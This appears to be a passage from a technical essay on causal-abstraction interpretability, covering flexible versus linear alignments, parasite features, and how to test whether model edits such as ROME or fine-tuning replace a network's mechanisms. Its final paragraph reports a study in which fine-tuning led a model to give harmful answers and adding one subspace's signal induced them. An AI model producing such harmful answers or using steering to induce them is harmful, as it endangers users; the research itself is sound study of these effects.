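How much a refitted alignment proves depends on how flexible it is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies alignments that apply an invertible function $\phi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then apply $\phi^{-1}$. In DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation. The paper proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

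The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every output has some activation that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can then map each combination of swapped coordinates to an activation that produces the required output. The proof also assumes a countable set of inputs and an algorithm whose steps can follow the order of the network's layers. The network itself has to solve the task, because $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ cancel when the base and source are the same input, so no alignment can change the network's ordinary answer.

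The experiments show that gradient descent can find such functions. On the hierarchical equality task, a flexible $\phi$ reached an IIA above 80% in a small network with random, untrained weights. In the trained network, linear alignments got much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two equality variables are no longer stored separately there. With the flexible $\phi$, this difference between layers disappeared.

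Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and the language model has to name the recipient. In the high-level model, a single variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible alignments reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size.

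After an edit, the replacement model and the override model both give "Rome" on ordinary prompts, so the theorem can apply to both. A flexible enough refitted alignment could make either one fit perfectly, and we then couldn't use the fit to decide which one is right. The old table fails on the unswapped prompt, but we already knew that from the network's answer.

### Restricted alignments and controls

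The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that it works on new data. Sutter and colleagues call the construction in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. In their experiments, alignments generalised to new prompts that reused the training names, but IIA was low when the test prompts used different names.

For edits, this suggests refitting the alignment only on swaps that don't involve the edited fact, so that the search can't memorise the new answer, and then testing it on swaps that do. If the alignment fails this test, the network may still produce "Rome" for the tower, but it doesn't store the new location the way it stores other locations.

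Most researchers avoid the dilemma by allowing only linear alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the definition of implementation depend on which translations we allow, and gives a reason to favour linear ones. Information that a linear function can decode is probably also easy for later parts of the system to read. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known in 2025 to store a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

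In the largest Pythia model, linear alignments also gave more believable results. The model began to learn the naming task around training step 3,000, and the linear IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. An eight-layer flexible alignment had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training. Sutter and colleagues find this contrast suggestive but can't formally justify preferring the linear result. The linear IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear alignment may learn part of the task.

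*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear alignment can connect two directions in the way Makelov and colleagues described, even when the directions concern unrelated concepts. In a numerical version of the paper's main example, one coordinate, $g$, is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. Another coordinate, $n$, determines whether the verb is "is" (negative $n$) or "are" (positive $n$).

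For example, suppose the base is (−2, −1), a prompt about one man, and the source is (2, −1), a prompt about one woman. A swap along the direction in which $g$ and $n$ increase equally changes the base to (0, 1), so the network outputs "are". This result fits an absurd high-level model in which women take plural verbs, as does every other swap between a man and a woman in this example, whether the subjects are singular or plural. *Parasite Features* reports similar results in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations.

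A rank-one fact edit makes the same kind of connection in the weights, since $v$ responds to the tower and $u$ pushes the output towards "Rome". If a refitted alignment matches the new table, the connection could come from the edit or from the alignment. To check, we can search for an alignment with the new table in the *unedited* network. If swapping the tower's value into other prompts produces "Rome" there too, the alignment can create the fact without any edit, so its success in the edited network is not evidence that the edit replaced the mechanism.

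Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how high the score can go when the network has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues also mention remedies from the older debate about probes, such as controlling for memorisation and plotting accuracy against the complexity of the alignment. That debate never settled how much complexity to allow, so these controls make the result easier to judge but don't set a limit on it.

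### When a changed representation is harmless

A frozen alignment can also fail when the high-level mechanisms are unchanged, because fine-tuning can change both how a network encodes a variable and how later layers read it. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which changes of representation always leave those mechanisms intact.

Suppose each high-level variable in an exact abstraction has its own block of coordinates. The abstraction then survives any invertible change within a block, followed by any rearrangement of coordinates with matching ranges, provided that the alignment, the mechanisms and the interventions change accordingly. These are the only changes that preserve every possible abstraction built on the blocks.

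Other changes can break an abstraction. Suppose two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each aligned with their own high-level variable, and we replace the first with a bit that is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. The new pair holds the same information, but setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the second bit into the first. This operation depends on the current state, so it no longer fixes one block to a constant. A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction, for example if the high-level model ignores the part that changed.

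This result helps interpret the case where only the refitted alignment works. A ROME edit changes one matrix, and later layers still process the residual stream with their original weights. Because those weights haven't adapted to new coordinates, a harmless change of representation is an unlikely explanation. Such a change is much more plausible after LoRA training in every layer.

An experiment by Zaghw and colleagues suggests a way to check whether an abstraction survives an edit. They trained autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) on synthetic data, ran pairs of them on the same inputs and fitted maps between matching blocks. They used these maps to transfer interventions from a reference network to the others. Four of the ten networks reconstructed the data well enough, and in those four the transferred interventions had an error of at most 0.012, compared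 with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction.

We could do the same with an original and an edited language model by running both on prompts about unedited facts, fitting a map between their activations, and using the map to carry over the old alignment. The fitting never uses the outcome of a swap, so we can't tune the map to produce the predicted answers. But the guarantee covers only exact abstractions and hard interventions on whole blocks, and the experiment used an architecture that matched the synthetic data.

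### Abstractions that hold on some prompts

An edited network might follow the new table on plain questions and the override model when the context is distracting. The combined models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) can express this. They divide the inputs into groups and use a different high-level model for each. A trivial model, which makes no claim about how the network gets from input to output, covers the remaining inputs.

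In one experiment, GPT-2 Small was fine-tuned to add three numbers. The numbers were separate in early layers, and by layer 11 the network had added them all. In between, every causal model with a partial sum fitted only some of the swaps. Combining causal models helped more clearly on a second task, with 64 logical expressions. Single models explained about half of the expressions or fewer with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, while two of the combinations explained 75% and 88%.

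Pîslar and colleagues define a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs it does not assign to the trivial model. For edits, this measure has the same problem as average IIA. A combined model could use the old table for 999 facts and the trivial model for the edited one. Its strength would be 99.9%, even though it would include no hypothesis about the edit.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the groups automatically. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which guards against groups that exist only in the sample.

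In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements about people and drinks and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that a variable holds the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of the input pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last. On new inputs, a rule based on position selected a group of inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, and a classifier using the model's internal features selected a group with 98%.

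The results of a second experiment, on facts about cities, should be interpreted more cautiously. An alignment for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so an alignment that did nothing would also score well there. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment doesn't represent language in general.

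We could apply this method to an edit by building the graph of successful swaps before and after it and seeing which connections disappear. If they disappear only for prompts with a certain kind of context, that context may control the gate. But Li and colleagues first discard inputs that the model answers incorrectly. After an edit, this would remove the paraphrases that still produce "Paris", which are some of the best evidence that the edit didn't replace the mechanism.

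### What existing comparisons measure

No published study appears to measure IIA before and after a model edit or fine-tuning run with both frozen and refitted alignments. Sutter and colleagues came closest with their experiment on Pythia's training checkpoints, but they fitted a new alignment at each checkpoint. Prakash and colleagues tested the same attention heads in LLaMA-7B and its fine-tuned versions, and found that the heads kept their roles. However, they tested whole heads rather than a learned subspace, and the arithmetic fine-tuning wasn't supposed to change the high-level model.

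*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) also refits its maps at each checkpoint, in a model that learns to control a robot. Its alignment score measures, without any swaps, how much intention-related structure survives from pretraining. The score fell sharply from 62.74% early in fine-tuning and only partly recovered. Success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout, while success on unfamiliar ones closely followed the alignment score over six checkpoints. A model can therefore perform well on its training task despite losing some of this structure, though a correlation over six points doesn't show that the loss caused the failures on unfamiliar tasks.

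Nadaf provides causal evidence that one subspace matters both before and after fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the model gave no harmful answers on any of 83 groups of questions, compared with a rate of 34.0% after normal training. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's signal to the original model also produced harmful answers, and at high doses it produced more than fine-tuning did. The subspace can therefore steer both models, as a frozen alignment would require. But an alignment must also identify the variable's value on each ordinary prompt, and adding a signal doesn't test that.
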